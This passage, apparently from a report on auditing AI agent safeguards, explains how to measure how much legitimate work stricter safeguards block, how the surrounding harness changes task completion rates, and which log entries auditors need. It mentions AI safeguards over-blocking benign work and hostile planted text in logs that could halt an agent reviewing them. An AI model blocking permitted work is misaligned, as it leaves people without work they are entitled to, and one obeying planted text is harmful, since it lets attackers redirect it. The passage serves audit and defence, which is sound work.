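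Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two products as the same model with different safeguards. An evaluator with access to both could run the same benign tasks on each to measure how much work the stricter safeguards stop, and matched harmful tasks to measure what those safeguards prevent.

The harness, the program around the model, also affects the results. In *AgentBoundary*, GPT-5.5 completed 28.1% of the hard benign tasks when run in Codex and 36.6% when run in OpenClaw. An audit of one product may therefore not apply to another that uses the same model.

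| Log entry | What an auditor can learn from it |
|---|---|
| The request, the proposed action and the permissions in force | Whether the work was legitimate |
| Every action, including those allowed | The total needed to calculate a rate |
| The gate, its version, its verdict and any stated reason | Which check stopped the work |
| The model that answered each step | Whether a fallback model did part of the task |
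| Times of the request, the answer and any expiry | Waiting time and unanswered requests |
| The documents and sources the agent had read | Whether blocks cluster around planted text |
| The final state of the files or accounts | Whether the agent finished the work |
| Appeals, and a random sample of blocks with reviewers' decisions | How many mistakes the appeals miss |

These records can contain passwords, customer data and text from attackers. A company can replace names with codes and limit who sees the full text, but if it removes the text, no one can judge whether a block was right. If an agent helps audit the logs, hostile text in them could stop that agent too, so a person or a simple program should be able to produce the basic counts without the agent.
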